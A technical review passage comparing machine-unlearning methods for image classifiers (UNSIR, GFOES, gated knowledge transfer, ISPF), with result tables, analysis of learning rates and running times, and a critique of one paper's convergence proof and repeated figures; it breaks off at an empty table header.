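UNSIR's retain accuracy was 7.3 points below the retrained model's with one class removed and 8.5 points below with seven, so by that standard the repair step did not really improve as more classes were removed. Tarun and colleagues write that the step becomes more effective, bringing retain accuracy closer to the original model's. With seven classes removed, retain accuracy is higher than the original's, but telling three classes apart is much easier than telling ten apart, and retraining benefits from this too.

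On CIFAR-100, with 50 pictures per retained class, removing one class reduced retain accuracy from 78.68% to 75.36%. After removing 60 classes, retain accuracy was 75.51%, compared with 83.62% for the retrained model, and forget accuracy was 0.47%.

Other groups have since run UNSIR on more accurate CIFAR-10 networks, where removing one class usually reduced retain accuracy by less. Zheng and colleagues report a fall from 95.53% to 93.27%, with a forget accuracy of 2.90%. Gao and colleagues report a fall from 93.98% to 91.84%, with a forget accuracy of 0.48%. Forgetting was less complete when Zheng and colleagues removed three classes, as the network still recognised 13.50% of the pictures it was meant to forget.

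Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, found a larger problem with UNSIR when they used it to remove 60 classes from CIFAR-100. ResNet-18's retain accuracy fell from 81.65% to 67.45%, and forget accuracy was 8.48%, even though they had doubled the size of the retained sample. They had also replaced Adam, which they took to be the original optimiser, with stochastic gradient descent because UNSIR's results were much worse with Adam.

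### Results on faces

UNSIR did worse on face recognition, which is closer to the deletion requests that motivated the method. Tarun and colleagues used 100 people from VGGFace2 and kept 100 pictures of each remaining person. They tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives forget accuracy and then retain accuracy after UNSIR, in per cent.

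| People removed | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 / 72.79 | 4.81 / 82.90 |
| 20 | 0.15 / 73.26 | 26.00 / 85.21 |
| 40 | 6.71 / 78.66 | 25.10 / 85.33 |
| 60 | 8.62 / 79.16 | 8.48 / 87.82 |

After the procedure to remove 20 people, the vision transformer still recognised 26% of their pictures, and its accuracy on the other 80 people had fallen from 91.52% to 85.21%. Anyone who had asked for deletion could reasonably object to that result.

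Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different random set of 100 people. Their ResNet-18 reached a forget accuracy of zero in all four cases, with a retain accuracy of 93.80% after one person was removed. Their vision transformer, however, still correctly classified all of the pictures of a single removed person, up from 98.82% before unlearning. It correctly classified 79.95% of the removed people's pictures after 20 removals and 48.85% after 60.

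That last result suggests that the procedure barely changed the network, possibly because the learning rates were too low to overwrite a class in one epoch. For the vision transformer, Tarun and colleagues used 0.0001 for impairing and 0.00002 for repairing, compared with 0.01 and 0.001 for the ResNet-18 on the same faces. Neither group tested this explanation on faces.

Peng and colleagues also had to reduce λ from 0.1 to 0.001, because face pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR pictures, which makes the penalty on the noise much larger. They increased the sample size from 100 to 500 because the repair step otherwise had too little data to work acceptably. A provider that had kept only a small sample could not increase it in this way.

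UNSIR also lost its speed advantage. With the ResNet-18, removing one person took 1,287 seconds. Retraining took 652 seconds because it started from a network pretrained on other pictures and needed only five epochs. Removing 60 people took 5,917 seconds, more than half of which was spent making a separate batch of noise for each person, while retraining without them took 290 seconds. A provider with the full retained set would have no reason to use UNSIR in that case.

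### How much retained data it needs

Tarun and colleagues also varied the share of retained data when removing one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18. The table gives forget accuracy followed by retain accuracy, in per cent. The original model had a forget accuracy of 81.01% and a retain accuracy of 77.86%.

| Retained share | Pictures per class | After impair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 43.43 / 13.95 | 0.89 / 34.81 |
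| 10% | 500 | 0.29 / 51.05 | 0.00 / 64.45 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 0.69 / 66.22 | 0.00 / 67.05 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 0.78 / 68.26 | 0.00 / 70.82 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 0.00 / 68.43 | 0.00 / 71.91 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.00 / 70.90 | 0.00 / 73.07 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 0.09 / 72.25 | 0.00 / 74.03 |

Forgetting needed very little retained data, but preserving the other classes needed much more. Increasing the retained share from 1% to 10% added almost 30 points of retain accuracy, and increasing it from 10% to 60% added fewer than ten. Even with 60%, the network was 3.8 points below the original model. The table has no result for 5%, the smallest share in Song and colleagues' main experiments, but the final retain accuracy would presumably fall between the 34.81% reached with 1% and the 64.45% reached with 10%.

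The rows differ in the number of weight updates as well as the amount of data, because an epoch on a larger sample contains more updates. With batches of 256, the repair step has two updates at 1%, 18 at 10% and 106 at 60%. If the number of noise images stayed at 5,120, they made up 92% of the impair step's images at 1% and 16% at 60%. More repair epochs might therefore have recovered some of the accuracy lost at 1%. Tarun and colleagues found that extra repair steps could raise retain accuracy a little further, but they do not report that test for different retained shares.

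The result after the impair step at 1% fits the calculation for the classifier head. Nearly all the training images were noise with the forgotten label, and few retained images pushed that class's score back down. A network trained this way would probably give the forgotten label to almost anything, which would explain why it still recognised 43.43% of the forgotten images while retain accuracy had fallen to 13.95%. Two repair updates then reduced forget accuracy to 0.89%.

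Differences of a few points between rows may not be meaningful, because the 20% row has a retain accuracy of 67.05% while the main experiment reached 71.06% with the same number of images per class.

### The range of workable learning rates

The learning rate had a larger effect than moderate changes in the share of data retained. The table gives results for removing one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18 at different learning rates, again with forget accuracy before retain accuracy.

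| Impair rate | Repair rate | After impair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 / 29.38 | 0.00 / 37.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.70 / 24.17 | 0.00 / 41.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.10 / 68.28 | 0.00 / 71.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 72.06 / 77.75 | 0.80 / 69.45 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 / 63.75 | 0.00 / 11.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.50 / 63.75 | 0.00 / 30.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 / 63.75 | 0.00 / 71.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.50 / 63.75 | 0.10 / 71.18 |

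Raising the impair rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered final retain accuracy by 30 points, a loss the repair step could not reverse. A repair rate of 0.1 was even more harmful, because the repair step then reduced retain accuracy from 63.75% to 30.85% instead of restoring it. The workable settings were an impair rate of about 0.01 to 0.02 and a repair rate of 0.001 to 0.01. The impair rate had a similar upper limit for AllCNN, a small network made entirely of convolutional layers, whose retain accuracy was 28.5% at an impair rate of 0.1.

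The results at an impair rate of 0.001 raise doubts about how much the noise contributes. After that impair step, the network still recognised 72.06% of the forgotten pictures, and its retain accuracy was almost unchanged. The repair step then reduced forget accuracy to 0.80%, although it used only retained pictures. AllCNN's forget accuracy similarly fell from 77.00% after impairing to 3.35% after repairing. Most of the measured forgetting in these two runs therefore happened during the repair step, when training no longer used the noise.

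Song and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned on retained data alone. With a high learning rate, the model forgot most of the class but performed worse on the others. The weak impair step could still have made the class easier to forget without a visible change in accuracy. A run with the same repair step and no noise would distinguish between the two explanations.

In both of these runs, the repair step also lowered retain accuracy, by 8.3 points for the ResNet-18 and 10.8 for AllCNN. A repair rate of 0.01 can therefore harm a network that has little damage to repair. A lower repair rate worked much better for AllCNN. After impairing at 0.02, repairing at 0.001 gave a retain accuracy of 80.9% and a forget accuracy of 0.3%, compared with 73.62% and 0% when repairing at 0.01.

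As with fine-tuning, the provider could detect a rate that was much too high by testing on retained pictures it had set aside, but not one that was too low. When Peng and colleagues tested removing one person from the vision transformer, retain accuracy was 94.60%, close to the original 95.24%, so a check on the remaining people would have suggested the unlearning had gone well.

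## Training a generator of erasure samples

UNSIR optimises its noise only to have a very low probability of belonging to the forgotten class. This step doesn't measure how much the noise will harm the other classes, so the repair step has to undo the harm with whatever retained images are left. GFOES, a method by Song and colleagues, is designed to estimate the harm while it is making the images. It trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, and repeatedly simulates how training on those images would affect the classifier.

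The name combines the terms Generative Feedback Network, which is the generator with its training loop, and Optimal Erasure Samples, which are the images the generator produces.

### What counts as an erasure sample

Erasure samples are synthetic images labelled as the forgotten class. Suppose again that the class is trucks. The original network should have a high loss on the samples when their label is "truck", and training on them should leave the loss on the retained classes about where it was. In the formal definition, a set of samples is optimal if, among all candidate sets D′, it minimises

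−λ L(D′; θ_0) + (1 − λ) L(D_rs; θ′)

where θ′ = θ_0 − η ∇L(D′ ∪ D_rs; θ_0)

The first term uses the original network, and the second uses a copy trained for one step on the candidate samples and the retained sample together. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

Song and colleagues also write that the loss on the samples should be low after unlearning, so that the network has learned the false label. Their formula omits this condition, and the later fine-tuning has to achieve it.

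GFOES deliberately generates erasure samples that the network scores as very unlike trucks. Newatia and colleagues justify storing a gradient from training by saying that "we cannot unlearn from nothing". That claim is too strong when the goal is to forget a whole class, because the classifier's weights contain a good deal of information about trucks. But GFOES, like UNSIR, uses this information only to move away from trucks, and many different images would do that.

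### The generator's training loop

Searching directly over all possible sets of images would be intractable, so the method searches over the generator's weights φ instead. Each round has six steps:

1. Draw random numbers z from a normal distribution and turn them into images G(z; φ).
2. Run the images through the original network and compute L_max, the cross-entropy loss for the label "truck".
3. Copy the original network and train the copy on the images, labelled "truck", together with the retained sample.
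4. Compute L_min, the copy's loss on the retained sample.
5. Adjust φ to reduce λ/L_max + (1 − λ)L_min.
6. Adjust λ and discard the copy.

Every copy starts from the original weights θ_0, and the real classifier does not change until the generator is finished. The generator trains for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.004.

Song and colleagues describe the third step as one epoch of training, but their formula contains a single gradient step. An epoch on a 10% sample of CIFAR-10, in their batches of 32, would take 141 steps for the retained pictures alone. The number of steps matters because the generator affects L_min only through the copy's weights, so learning from L_min requires differentiating through the copy's training. This is manageable for one step but takes a lot of memory for 141. If the code treated the copy's weights as constants, L_min would not influence the generator. The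 paper does not explain how the calculation works.

For a single small step, the effect of L_min is easy to derive. Let g_r be the gradient of the loss on the retained sample and g_s the gradient on the generated images, both with respect to the classifier's weights. If the training loss is the sum of the two losses, then

L_min ≈ L(D_rs; θ_0) − η g_r · (g_r + g_s)

Only g_s depends on the generator, so reducing L_min means increasing g_r · g_s. The training therefore favours images that move the classifier's weights in a direction that also helps the retained classes, or at least hurts them little.

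In an invented example, a classifier has two weights and g_r = (1, 0). One candidate image has the gradient (−1, 2) and another has (0.5, 2). Training on the first raises the retained loss by about η, while training on the second lowers it by about η/2. If the original network has the same loss on both images, UNSIR's main term favours neither, but GFOES favours the second.

A weakness is that the method computes L_min on the same pictures the copy has just trained on. With 25 pictures per class, as in the 5% sample of CIFAR-100, the generator might learn to protect those pictures better than the classes they represent. A provider could set some pictures aside for computing L_min, but would then have fewer for training.

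### Why the objective uses a reciprocal

The formal definition subtracts the forgetting loss, so the generator's objective would be (1 − λ)L_min − λL_max. Like the full-access objective, it has no minimum, so the generator could keep lowering it by raising L_max, even as the damage to the retained classes grew.

With λ = 0.5, raising L_max from 10 to 20 improves the subtractive objective by 5, enough to outweigh a rise in L_min from 0.3 to 10. But at L_max = 10 the network already assigns the images a probability of only about 0.005% of being trucks, so raising L_max further has no useful effect. With the reciprocal, the same increase in L_max improves the objective by only 0.025, which outweighs a rise in L_min of at most 0.05.

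The gradient shows the same thing:

∇(1/L_max) = −∇L_max / L_max²

Minimizing the reciprocal still increases L_max, but it scales the gradient by 1/L_max². This factor is 1/4 when L_max is 2 and 1/100 when it is 10. For images that the network still classifies as trucks, the loss is low and the factor is much larger, for example 100 when L_max is 0.1.

Song and colleagues also clip gradients, which alone would limit the size of each step. But clipping the gradient's overall length would not change the balance between the two terms, so the reciprocal has a separate purpose. Their experiments do not compare the reciprocal with subtraction, so its practical benefit is untested.

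### Adjusting the balance

After each round, the procedure updates λ by

λ ← λ + η(1/L_max − L_min)

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The generator's weights change to lower the objective, while λ changes to raise it, so the emphasis shifts to whichever term is currently larger. If L_max is 5 and L_min is 0.3, the bracket equals −0.1. Then λ falls, and the next round puts slightly more weight on protecting the retained classes.

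It is hard to tell how much this mattered in the experiments, because Song and colleagues give neither λ's starting value nor the number of updates. If λ shares the generator's learning rate of 0.004, as the pseudocode suggests, a bracket of −0.1 lowers it by 0.0004 per update. With one update per epoch, λ would fall by only 0.008 over the whole training run. With one update per batch on a 10% CIFAR-10 sample, there would be 2,820 updates, enough to push λ to zero from any starting point and switch off the forgetting term.

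λ can settle strictly between 0 and 1 only where 1/L_max equals L_min. The provider doesn't have to choose λ by hand, but the balance point is somewhat arbitrary. With a retained loss of 0.2, the terms balance at L_max = 5, where the network assigns the images a 0.7% chance of being trucks. On a harder dataset with a retained loss of 1, they balance at L_max = 1, where the chance is 37%, too high for the images to count as the opposite of a truck.

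### Erasure and recovery

With the generator trained, the provider fine-tunes the real classifier in two phases of one epoch each. The erasure phase uses the erasure samples and the retained sample at a learning rate of 0.004, and minimises

L(D*; θ) + L(D_rs; θ)

where D* is the set of erasure samples. The recovery phase uses only the retained sample, at 0.0004.

Both terms of the erasure loss have a positive sign, so training teaches the network to classify erasure samples as trucks. Song and colleagues' general objective for the few-shot zero-glance setting does not describe GFOES, because its synthetic term has the opposite sign. A negative sign would make sense for images resembling trucks, where the aim is to make the network fail. But erasure samples already have a high loss, and raising it further would only reinforce the network's existing predictions.

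GFOES's two phases closely follow UNSIR's impair and repair steps. Apart from how it makes the images, GFOES differs mainly in its learning rates. Its second phase uses a tenth of the first phase's rate, while UNSIR's repair step on CIFAR-10 used half the rate of its impair step.

The same rates worked for AllCNN on Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. This is useful because a zero-glance provider has no truck pictures to tune them with. It is unknown whether the rates would also work for a vision transformer, on which UNSIR did badly.

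### Results with one class removed

Both GFOES and UNSIR reached a forget accuracy of zero in every setting Song and colleagues tried. The table gives retain accuracy (%) after removing one class using 5% of the retained data.

| Dataset | Original model | UNSIR | GFOES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.21 | 86.29 | 88.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.23 | 84.00 | 86.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.47 | 64.21 | 66.34 |

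GFOES lowered retain accuracy by 3.9 to 5.1 points, and UNSIR lowered it by 5.9 to 7.3. With a 20% sample, GFOES came within 1.6 points of the original model on all three datasets. Removing more classes did not make the drop much larger. With a 5% sample, retain accuracy fell from 91.56% to 86.52% when four CIFAR-10 classes were removed, and from 71.49% to 67.00% when ten CIFAR-100 classes were removed.

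The main experiments cover 18 combinations of dataset, number of classes and sample size. GFOES had higher retain accuracy than UNSIR, a much simpler method, in all 18. The lead was modest, ranging from 1.0 to 3.7 points and averaging 2.2.

UNSIR looks better here than in its original tests, which also removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. With 10% of the retained data, UNSIR lowered retain accuracy by 13.4 points in the original tests but by only 6.0 points in those of Song and colleagues. The most likely reason is the starting network. Song and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs, and it scored 90.23% on the retained classes, whereas the original network trained for 40 epochs and scored 77.86%. A network that separates its classes by wider margins can presumably tolerate a larger disturbance before it makes mistakes. UNSIR also did less damage when other groups ran it on more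 accurate networks.

Batch size may have contributed. If UNSIR ran with batches of 32, like GFOES, its repair step on a 10% sample made 141 updates, compared with 18 if it used the original batches of 256. UNSIR's longer running time, 27 seconds here and less than four originally, also suggests smaller batches, but the graphics cards were different. Song and colleagues write that they took each older method's settings from its original publication, but they don't say whether that included the batch size.

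### What the erasure samples contribute

Song and colleagues varied the data in the erasure phase and the learning rates of both phases to find out which parts of GFOES matter. Each version used a 10% retained sample for recovery. A "high" learning rate is 0.004 and a "low" one is 0.0004. Each cell gives forget accuracy, then retain accuracy, after one class is removed.

| Data in the erasure phase | Learning rates | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
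|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure samples and retained sample | High, then low (GFOES) | 0.00 / 89.45 | 0.00 / 87.54 | 0.00 / 68.72 |
| Erasure samples and retained sample | High in both | 0.00 / 62.32 | 0.00 / 58.66 | 0.00 / 39.12 |
| Erasure samples and retained sample | Low in both | 37.29 / 89.85 | 33.15 / 88.19 | 30.24 / 70.54 |
| Erasure samples only | High, then low | 0.00 / 62.16 | 0.00 / 60.81 | 0.00 / 40.94 |
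| Erasure samples only | High in both | 0.00 / 48.36 | 0.00 / 45.20 | 0.00 / 27.26 |
| Erasure samples only | Low in both | 34.29 / 84.94 | 30.98 / 80.53 | 26.23 / 62.06 |

The erasure samples did little at the low learning rate. With them, the CIFAR-10 network still recognised 33.15% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 38.70% after fine-tuning on the retained sample alone. They helped much more when a high learning rate was followed by a low one. Under that schedule, retained data alone gave a forget accuracy of 11.30% and a retain accuracy of 77.16%, and adding the erasure samples improved these to 0% and 87.54%.

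Real images were just as necessary in the erasure phase. Without them, retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.81%, almost 27 points lower than with the full method. Evidently, the samples still do harm when used alone, even though the generator was trained to limit L_min. This is to be expected, because every simulated update also included the retained sample.

The effect of adding erasure samples to the retained sample depends on the rate used in the second phase, which is hard to explain. On CIFAR-10, adding them lowered retain accuracy from 65.01% to 58.66% when both phases used the high rate, but raised it by more than ten points when the second phase used the low rate. The first phase is the same under both schedules and the second uses only retained pictures, so the erasure samples would have to leave the network in a state that is unusually easy to repair at a low rate and to damage at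 a high one. The other two datasets show the same reversal, so it is probably not just chance, but Song and colleagues do not discuss it.

It would have been more informative to put UNSIR's noise through GFOES's two phases at GFOES's learning rates, and to train the generator without L_min. Without these tests, the two-point lead over UNSIR could come from the simulated updates, which are the new idea, or from a gentler second phase. UNSIR's original experiments suggest the second explanation is possible, because lowering the repair learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised AllCNN's retain accuracy by seven points, although it made no real difference to the ResNet-18.

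### Running time

The table gives the time in seconds for removing one class on a single graphics card.

| Dataset | UNSIR | GFOES | Generator's share of GFOES | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 278 | 263 | 1,458 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27 | 620 | 598 | 10,816 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43 | 1,166 | 1,126 | 16,198 |

On CIFAR-10, GFOES took 23 times as long as UNSIR and about a seventeenth as long as retraining. Training the generator took 96% of that time, and the two fine-tuning phases took 22 seconds.

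The comparison with retraining is less relevant to a few-shot provider because the timed retraining probably used the whole retained set, which such a provider does not have. Song and colleagues do not state how much data it used, but retraining on CIFAR-10 ran for 100 epochs at about 108 seconds each, while the two fine-tuning epochs took 22 seconds together. The retraining must therefore have used far more pictures than the retained sample. If time grows in proportion to the number of pictures, retraining on a 5% sample would take about 540 seconds, slightly less than GFOES. It would also produce a much worse classifier, so this provider's reason to choose GFOES over retraining is accuracy rather than speed.

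This method takes about ten minutes longer than UNSIR, but its retain accuracy is two points higher. The extra time seems worthwhile for an occasional request, if the advantage is real. Song and colleagues also argue that UNSIR leaves the forgotten class intact in the network's features, which forget accuracy cannot show.

Removing four CIFAR-10 classes took 517 seconds, less than removing one, probably because there were fewer retained images to process. A single generator served all four classes, whereas UNSIR makes a separate batch of noise for each. However, the formulas give the generator only random numbers as input and do not specify how it makes different images for different labels.

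### The convergence proof

An appendix to the extended version contains a proof that the generator's training converges. Write F(φ) for the retention loss and G(φ) for the forgetting loss, so that the objective is

J(φ, λ) = λ/G(φ) + (1 − λ)F(φ)

The theorem shows that in at least one of T updates, the sum of the squared gradients of J with respect to φ and λ is at most a constant divided by T. The proof assumes that F and G are L-smooth, that φ stays in a bounded region, and that G never falls below some positive number.

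The first mistake concerns smoothness. A function is L-smooth if

‖∇F(φ) − ∇F(φ′)‖ ≤ L‖φ − φ′‖

L-smoothness limits how fast the gradient can change, but the proof uses L as a bound on the gradient itself. The function φ²/2 is smooth with L = 1, yet its gradient at φ = 100 is 100. The mistake is easy to repair if φ stays in a bounded region, because the gradient is then bounded and that bound can replace L. The algorithm has no step that keeps φ in such a region, so its boundedness remains an assumption.

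The second mistake is more serious. The proof relies on J being bounded to limit the total size of the changes in J. This would work if both updates lowered J, since J could not fall forever. But generator updates lower J and updates of λ raise it, so the changes can keep cancelling, and their total size can grow without limit while J stays bounded.

A small example meets all the assumptions and contradicts the theorem. Let φ be a single number between −1.5 and 1.5, let F always equal 2, and let G = 1/(2 + φ). The objective then simplifies to

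J = 2 + λφ

Suppose φ starts at 1 and λ at 0, with a step size of 0.05, which is small enough for the theorem to apply. First λ rises to its upper limit of 1 while φ falls. Once φ is negative, λ falls too, and both stop changing when λ reaches zero with φ close to −1. The gradient with respect to λ equals φ, so it stays near −1, and the sum of squared gradients never comes near zero. A correct theorem would have to allow for λ stopping at one of its limits, and would need a different argument for the rate.

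The generator may still train successfully in practice. Even a valid proof would show only that training converges, and a converged generator could produce samples that do not make the classifier forget real trucks. All the evidence for forgetting comes from the experiments.

### Repeated figures and missing details

The paper reports the same six forget accuracies for gradient ascent on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, from 36.87% to 20.36%, identical to two decimal places. Its CIFAR-10 figures are different. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 experiments used different images and networks, and the larger removals covered four classes in one and ten in the other. One set of figures is almost certainly a copying error, but the paper doesn't show which.

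The tests of GFOES's components contain a similar repetition. When the model is fine-tuned on the retained sample alone at the low rate, the results for removing several classes are identical to those for removing one on all three datasets. GFOES's retain accuracies in the multi-class tests, 89.12% on Fashion-MNIST and 87.93% on CIFAR-10, match the main single-class results for a 10% sample. The main multi-class results are 89.85% and 88.66%. The multi-class tests of the components are therefore unreliable, so the table above uses only the single-class ones.

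Some statements in the text also don't match the tables. Song and colleagues write that GFOES always had the highest retain accuracy, but when ten CIFAR-100 classes were removed with a 10% sample, the model inversion method of Yoon and colleagues scored 68.12% and GFOES 68.06%. The difference is trivial, and the model produced by the other method still recognised 14.85% of the forgotten pictures. The text also gives 0.004 as the learning rate for both phases of the full method, which would make it identical to the version that badly damaged the retained classes. The appendix has the correct recovery rate, 0.0004.

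The lack of repeated runs is a bigger problem. Song and colleagues report one figure per setting, without error bars, so readers cannot tell how much the results vary by chance. GFOES with one class removed and a 10% sample appears in both the main results and the component tests, with retain accuracies that differ by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If these were separate runs, they roughly suggest that chance variation is smaller than the average lead over UNSIR. UNSIR varied more in its original CIFAR-10 tests, where the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.5 and 1.4 points. A lead in all 18 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size in any one of them is uncertain.

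The paper also doesn't make clear which pictures the accuracies refer to. The definitions specify the training pictures in D_f and D_r, but a ResNet-18 usually fits nearly all its training pictures after 100 epochs, so a score of 90.23% looks more like accuracy on held-out pictures. The paper also omits the generator's architecture and the number of erasure samples. The architecture matters because GFOES, unlike UNSIR, has no penalty on large pixel values. A generator whose last layer limits its output would not need one.

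The version that Song and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings has the same three main tables and the same misprinted learning rate. It leaves out the appendix, which contains the proof, the correct learning rate and the multi-class component tests, but links to the code, where a reader could look for the missing details.

Independent replications would be more informative than a corrected table, but none seems to have appeared. Two other methods from 2026 address related problems. Newatia and colleagues report the variation between runs for their image experiments but do not compare their method with GFOES. Fan and colleagues unlearn people rather than classes. Neither group tests whether GFOES's two-point advantage over UNSIR replicates.

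## Replacing missing data with samples made from the model

UNSIR and GFOES generate images for the forgotten class but rely on real photographs to protect the other classes. A provider with no photographs would have to use the trained network to make substitutes, for example by adjusting an image's pixels until the network scores it like a real photograph of a car or ship.

The table lists seven methods that make such substitutes or try to do without them. Several of the papers use the term "zero-shot", but four of the methods need images that the zero-glance constraint forbids.

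| Method | Real pictures it needs | What it uses instead of the rest | Zero-glance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max noise | None | Noise optimised for each class | Yes |
| Gated knowledge transfer (GKT) | None | Generated images that pass a filter | Yes |
| Inhibited Synthetic PostFilter (ISPF) | None | Generated images with edited target scores | Yes |
| Few-shot model inversion | A few of the forgotten pictures | Images reconstructed from the network | No |
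| ZS-PAG | The forget set | Altered copies of the forgotten pictures | No |
| Representation Unlearning, zero-shot version | The forget set, plus the size of each class | Rows of the classifier head | No |
| MU-Mis | The forget set | Nothing | No |

### Noise for the retained classes

Chundawat and colleagues began by extending UNSIR. Their min-max method keeps UNSIR's error-maximising noise for the forgotten class and adds a batch of noise N_i for each retained class i, adjusting its pixels to minimise

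ℓ(i, f(N_i; θ_0))

The original network then classifies the noise N_i as class i with high confidence. Real pictures of cars also have a low loss, so the hope was that low-loss noise could replace them.

Most low-loss images don't show cars. An optimiser that can change every pixel freely will find patterns that raise the car score without containing wheels or windows. Training on those patterns preserves the network's outputs for them, but not necessarily for real cars.

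The results were poor in two opposite ways. With AllCNN on CIFAR-10, removing one class reduced retain accuracy from 84.05% to 20.48%. With LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST's handwritten digits, retain accuracy stayed at 96.96%, but the model still recognized the removed digit, with a forget accuracy of 99.37%. Chundawat and colleagues dropped the repair step because repairing on noise did not improve retain accuracy.

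The method did worse on harder datasets. *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) used it to remove five classes from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny ImageNet, and accuracy on the retained data fell to 1.2% and 0.5%, about what guessing would give. *Jellyfish* also replaces missing data with generated samples, but it uses error-minimising noise for the forgotten data too, so its substitutes for truck images are ones that the network does classify as trucks.

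### Gated knowledge transfer

The other method from Chundawat and colleagues trains a new network instead of changing the original. It uses knowledge distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The original network is the teacher. The student has the same architecture but starts with random weights, which contain no information about trucks, and the task is to transfer everything else from the teacher.

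A generator supplies the images. If T_k and S_k are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class k, their disagreement on an image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(T‖S) = Σ T_k log(T_k / S_k), summed over all classes k

The generator takes one training step to increase this disagreement, and the student then takes ten to reduce it. The student's loss also has a term that compares where in the image the two networks' intermediate layers respond most strongly.

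A filter stands between the generator and the student. An image x gets through only if

T_f(x) < ε for every forgotten class f

with ε = 0.01 by default. An image with a car probability of 0.95 and a truck probability of 0.004 gets through. With a truck probability of 0.03 it does not, even though the teacher still classifies it as a car.

This strictness is necessary. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning*, tried a looser filter that rejected only images the teacher classified as the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, an AllCNN student still recognised 65.67% of images from the forgotten class, averaged over forgetting each of the ten classes in turn. It had learned the class from the smaller probabilities in the teacher's output. For example, if the teacher classifies an image as a car but gives it a 20% chance of being a truck, the student can learn something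 about trucks.

Chundawat and colleagues tested four thresholds on a ten-class problem. At 0.5, the student never came close to the target performance. At 0.1, the probability that a uniform guess would assign to each class, training stalled around epoch 1,750 because the generator stopped producing images that passed. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both worked, and 0.01 was faster.

Even with a good threshold, training has to stop in time. As the student learns the retained classes, more of the remaining disagreement is about trucks, so the generator makes more truck-like images. Eventually enough information gets past the filter to raise forget accuracy. With AllCNN on MNIST, this happened abruptly around epoch 250, while with LeNet, forget accuracy stayed at zero throughout.

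The advice is to keep the last good checkpoint before the rise. Chundawat and colleagues report results from the checkpoint with the highest retain accuracy among those with zero forget accuracy. They needed pictures of the forgotten class to find it, which a zero-glance provider doesn't have, so the published figures are best cases.

The table gives retain accuracy, in per cent, before and after the removal of one class. Forget accuracy after removal was zero in every case. ResNet9 is a smaller network related to ResNet-18.

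| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN | 97.84 → 97.12 | 94.52 → 92.43 | 84.05 → 81.97 |
| LeNet | 98.15 → 95.79 | 85.69 → 78.27 | 59.80 → 41.32 |
| ResNet9 | 98.57 → 94.57 | 82.76 → 39.44 | 84.83 → 56.83 |

Losing only two points on CIFAR-10 without any real images is impressive, but only one architecture did so. ResNet9 lost 28 points on the same dataset. Chundawat and colleagues call the LeNet and ResNet9 results decent but less consistent, and do not explain the difference.

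Other groups mostly got results like the ResNet9 ones. Song and colleagues measured a retain accuracy of 55.23% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, down from 90.23%. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, they measured 46.17% with one class removed and 30.29% with ten. Zhang and colleagues got only 57.62% on CIFAR-10 even with AllCNN, but they built GKT on a different distillation procedure, so their test is not an exact repetition. Almudévar and Ortega ran GKT five times on CIFAR-10 and got an average of 46.6% with a standard deviation of 24 points, so the result of any single run is weak evidence.

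GKT is also slow. Song and colleagues' run on CIFAR-10 took 14,761 seconds, longer than their retraining run and 24 times as long as GFOES.

### How the filter slows the transfer

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the lost accuracy to the interaction between the generator and the filter. The generator is trained to produce samples on which the student and teacher disagree, and these are easiest to find in the class withheld from the student.

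Suppose the teacher gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a truck and the student gives it 0.001. The truck class then contributes 0.9 × log 900, or about 6.1, to the disagreement. If the teacher gives another image a 0.9 probability of being a car and the student gives it 0.6, the car class contributes only about 0.4. Training therefore pushes the generator towards trucks, but the filter discards them, so the student can never learn to match the teacher on them. In one run, meant to make a network forget the digit 7 in SVHN, 45% of the generated images were sevens and the filter rejected 78% of all images.

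Their method, ISPF, changes both parts. For the generator, it reverses the sign of the forgotten classes' terms, so that the loss to minimise is

−Σ T_k log(T_k / S_k) + Σ T_f log(T_f / S_f)

where k runs over the retained classes and f over the forgotten ones. Disagreement about cars still lowers the loss, but disagreement about trucks now raises it. With this change alone, only 2% of the generated images in the SVHN run were sevens. The filter still rejected 41%, because many images of other digits looked slightly like a seven.

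ISPF therefore drops the filter and edits the teacher's scores instead. It lowers the truck score to the lowest score of any class and divides the difference equally among the retained classes. For example, if a teacher with four classes scores an image 6 for truck, 4 for car, 1 for ship and −1 for frog, the truck score drops by 7 to −1 and each of the others gains 7/3. The truck probability falls from 87% to 0.06%, the car probability rises to 94.6%, and the student can train on the image.

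Setting the truck probability to zero and rescaling the rest would also give the car 94.6%, because adding the same amount to every retained score doesn't change the ratios between their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that their version worked better on both retention and forgetting, which is hard to explain because the two targets are nearly identical.

The table shows retain accuracy in per cent. "Plain distillation" copies the whole network, including the class to be forgotten, and gives an idea of how much distillation without data lowers accuracy by itself.

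| Network and task | Original | Plain distillation | GKT | ISPF | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
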